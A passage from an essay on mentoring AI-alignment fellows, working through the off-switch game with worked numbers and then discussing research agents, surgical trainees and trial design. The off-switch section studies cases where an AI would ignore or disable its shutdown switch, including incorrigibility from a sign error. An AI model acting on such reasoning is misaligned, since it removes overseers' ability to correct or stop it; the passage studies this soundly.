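Next he gives Alice the switch and has her use it only if she would dislike the hotel. She has a 60 per cent chance of liking it, and when she does it is worth 30 on average, so asking her is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, which is more than 10. He looks pleased, then says this was too easy and he must have assumed something he shouldn't have. He stops and hands the problem to Ruth.

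Ruth wonders whether Rob would still ask if it were almost sure of the answer. She changes the range to between −10 and 90, which makes it 90 per cent likely that Alice would like the hotel. Booking at once is now worth 40, and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Asking is still better, so Ruth concludes that an unsure AI will always ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved this for a human who always chooses correctly.

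Her mentor gives her a hint instead of naming that assumption, so that she gets practice in finding it: "Asking is ahead by half a point. What could use that up?" When she is still stuck ten minutes later, he adds scaffolding by suggesting that Alice might give the wrong answer. On the next problem he will give only a hint.

Ruth writes ε for the chance that Alice's answer is the opposite of what she wants. Asking is then worth

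0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε.

This is more than 40 only if ε is below 0.5/41, or about 1.2 per cent. Ruth has reached the objection that Neth (2025) made with the same numbers in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*. She then goes back to her mentor's range, where asking is worth 18 − 26ε, and finds that Rob would keep asking unless Alice was wrong more than about 31 per cent of the time. Rob therefore tolerates fewer mistakes from Alice when it is more confident.

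Ruth now has to defend this aloud to her mentor, who objects that Alice is unlikely to make a mistake about a hotel she would love. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled human error this way, with mistakes mostly occurring when little is at stake. Ruth replies that people also lie about what they want, even to themselves, and may do so about important things. Her mentor then argues that an AI should sometimes ignore the switch, since nobody would want a self-driving car to let a toddler turn it off. Ruth agrees about the toddler, but says the off switch was supposed to protect people whose programmers had got the AI's goals wrong. If Rob's obedience depends on its confidence, the programmers have to get that confidence right instead. Neth gives much the same reply.

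Afterwards they compare recordings of their two attempts. The mentor had tried his guess on a random switch, where it could fail, before he tried it on Alice. Ruth had tried a harder case too, but she stopped as soon as her idea passed. The mentor had become suspicious when everything was going well, and Ruth can practise doing that deliberately. The recordings also show that he failed to ask whether Rob might know things that Alice doesn't.

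Ruth could explore that next. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI that helps a user delete files. The user knows whether her computer runs the old or the new operating system, and the AI knows which system its code suits. If the AI always asks before running the code, the best average result is 1. If it runs old-style code at once and asks only about new-style code, the average is 1.75. So an AI that shares the user's goals and trusts her to choose well may still have a reason not to ask.

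She could also study an AI with a mistaken picture of what people value. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), named after the framework behind the off-switch game, describes how a programmer's sign error could lead an AI to ignore a shutdown command. Or she could study a limit that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged, that an AI with another source of information might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

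Ruth could check every step up to this point in an afternoon, but she can't calculate which of these questions to choose. Neth mentions the worry that nothing in current AI designs obviously corresponds to rules like "maximise the expected value". Ruth's mentor might think this makes the whole model pointless, while another might think it hardly matters.

### What programmes could change

Mentors could regularly spend an hour working on an unfamiliar problem in front of their fellows. Fellows otherwise see little of how a mentor decides what to try, and he would probably leave much of it out if he explained it afterwards, as the surgeons did. But an hour of floundering is a lot if he has only three hours a week for his fellows. The fellows may also copy his confidence, as Wittgenstein's students copied his gestures, because nobody can check on the spot whether he was right to drop an approach.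 It might help if he said in advance what would make him give up on an approach, so that the group could hold him to it.

Each fellow should probably have a second mentor who disagrees with the first. Safety researchers agreed so little about research proposals that a fellow who satisfies one may not satisfy the next. Scientists with more than one supervisor also went on to train more students. With two mentors, though, Ruth might spend her twelve weeks trying to please both. To avoid this, the second mentor could just read her plan and draft and tell her what would make the project worthless.

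Recent fellows could do much of the weekly coaching, as postdocs seem to do in biology laboratories and student instructors did at the Dutch business school. MATS could ask hundreds of alumni. If one of them spent two hours a week with each of four fellows, each fellow would have three hours of individual help instead of Ruth's one. But business courses and laboratory work rely on established methods. Someone who finished a year ago has seen few research questions succeed or fail, and may confidently pass on a misunderstanding. So mentors should still lead the discussions about which question to pursue.

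Fellows should eventually leave their mentor's topic, though probably not at the start. Scientists who worked on different topics from their mentor's tended to do best, but leaving early had no clear benefit. Mentors also give better criticism on topics they know well. A fellow might stay with the mentor's topic for the first twelve weeks and choose a new one for the extension, when there would be time to recover from a bad choice.

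Recordings could save mentors a lot of time. Every fellow in a cohort could watch a recording of one mentor working on the off-switch problem for an hour, pausing before each decision to write down what they would do. An interviewer could then ask the mentor why he had thought of a random switch and put his answers into written notes. If the notes suited the fellows' level, they might work about as well as a tutor, as texts did in physics. But a recording can't respond when a viewer misunderstands it, and the laser builders usually needed someone to talk to. Recordings would work best for things a mentor explains to every new fellow, leaving him more time for their drafts.

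### If agents do the apprentice's work

Apprentices have usually earned their teaching by doing small jobs the expert needed done. In *Shadow Learning* (2018), Matt Beane, who studies technology at work, examined what happened to surgical trainees when a surgical robot made their help unnecessary. He spent two years comparing traditional and robotic surgery at five sites, and also interviewed people at 13 leading teaching hospitals.

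Traditional surgery usually takes four hands, so the surgeon needs the trainee's help. With a robot, the surgeon can operate alone from one console while the trainee watches from another. In UC Santa Barbara's *Shining a Light on Shadow Learning* (2020), Beane says that trainees get ten to twenty times less practice as a result. When trainees did get a turn, surgeons constantly corrected them and kept taking back control.

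Only a minority of the trainees became competent. Those who did specialised in robotic surgery early, at the expense of their general training, and rehearsed on simulators or with videos. They also operated near the limit of their ability, with little of the supervision that hospital policy required. Beane thinks that, as a result, the supply of experts shrank relative to demand. In an earlier article for Robohub, he said his data came from one make of robot and mostly from urology, the specialty with the most experience of it, so trainees in other specialties may have fared no better.

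Newcomers to conceptual alignment can help by checking proofs, looking for counterexamples and summarising earlier work. But a model can now do Ruth's sum with ε in seconds, so her mentor has little need for her to do it, just as the surgeon at the console has little need for an assistant.

In experimental AI research, agents already do many of the small jobs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), summarised in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), reports on work inside the company. In October, agents completed 46 per cent of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Some of the rise may be because researchers became better at choosing what to delegate. The agents' performance was also uneven, and Udinmwen's *AI agents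 ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that they failed 75 per cent of complex tasks in one kind of coding.

Agents have done worse at open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents handled all the engineering, and their first hypotheses resembled those of the human researchers who wrote the papers. But those researchers reviewed the results as conference submissions and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6.

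The agents rejected their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, based on small tests, and never started over. Their own AI reviewer turned down every draft, and they mostly responded by adding caveats. Schoenfeld's students had a similar weakness before his course. The study of the agents covered only two questions, both experimental, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Stronger models have come out since, so these failures may already be less common.

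Human judgement may therefore become scarcer and more valuable. If agents do the small jobs but can't tell when to abandon an approach, programmes will need more people who can, while fewer newcomers will get the practice those jobs provide. Agents also produce more work for people to judge. For example, OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model on 6 October 2026, and the next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

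But slow training may produce good researchers too late. Cotra (2026) says in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Ruth might still be on her extension. If AI judgement is better than hers by then, her mentor should have spent the hours training her on alignment itself. OpenAI's researchers also seem unsure how long people will stay ahead. They credited humans with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra but said that the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. One had "no confidence" that researchers would keep their edge in ideas.

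Cotra calls the extrapolation naive, and the measured acceleration at Anthropic that prompted it was on clearly defined tasks, where agents are strongest. The extrapolation is still a good reason to doubt any plan that needs five years to work. It counts less against a twelve-week fellowship, in which a mentor spends about twelve hours one-on-one with each fellow. If Ruth then does two weeks of work that her mentor would otherwise have done, he saves several times the hours he spent with her.

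In the meantime, fellows shouldn't hand every small job to an agent. Ruth could do the sum herself, then ask a model to check it. Her mentor could also give her the log of an agent's failed project and ask when the agent should have started again. Agents keep far more complete records of their wrong turns than people do, so this would be an easy way to practise control strategies. Beane suggests AI could also help by teaching trainees when they struggle and advising mentors on when to step in.

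### How a programme could test itself

A programme could test whether its training works by allocating some places at random, then comparing the applicants who got them with those who didn't. For example, mentors could accept the clearly strong applicants, reject the clearly weak ones, and draw lots to give places to 30 of the 60 they can hardly tell apart. Some applicants may think this unfair, but applications are a weak guide to how fellows will do, so choosing between near-equals is already partly a matter of chance.

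A year later, everyone in both groups does the same two tasks. They look for the weakest step in an unfamiliar argument, such as the argument that Rob will always ask Alice, and they propose a question worth six months' work. They work under supervision so that the scores don't just reflect who has the best AI model. Researchers from outside the programme score the answers without knowing who wrote them.

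With 30 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only a very large effect, of about 0.73 standard deviations or more. It would miss a true effect of 0.3, the average for critical thinking courses, about four times in five. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of size d at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs about 15.7/d² people, so an effect of 0.3 requires roughly 175.

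Disagreement between raters increases the number of people the trial needs. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers, and about half of the variation in scores was subjective. If the same is true of one rater's scores in the trial, a true effect of 0.3 would appear as 0.3 × √0.5, or about 0.21, and each group would need about 360 people. Averaging four raters' scores would reduce that to about 220.

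MATS could run a trial of this kind with all its fellows, but not with theorists alone. Its largest cohort had 120 fellows. If it randomly assigned every fellow to one of two styles of mentoring, it would reach 350 people after three cohorts of that size, or about a year. If one fellow in ten works on theory, which is only a guess, MATS would have 36 theorists a year, and reaching 350 would take almost ten years.

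Testing everyone at the start would reduce the number of people needed. If those scores correlated at 0.7 with the final ones, adjusting for them would remove about half of the variation, and each group would need about 90 people instead of 175. Several programmes could also pool their results. Each mentor should have fellows in both groups, because otherwise the effect of a good mentor could be mistaken for the effect of the method. Recordings would be the easiest to test first, since a programme can send them to half the fellows in every stream, although some will probably share them with the other half.
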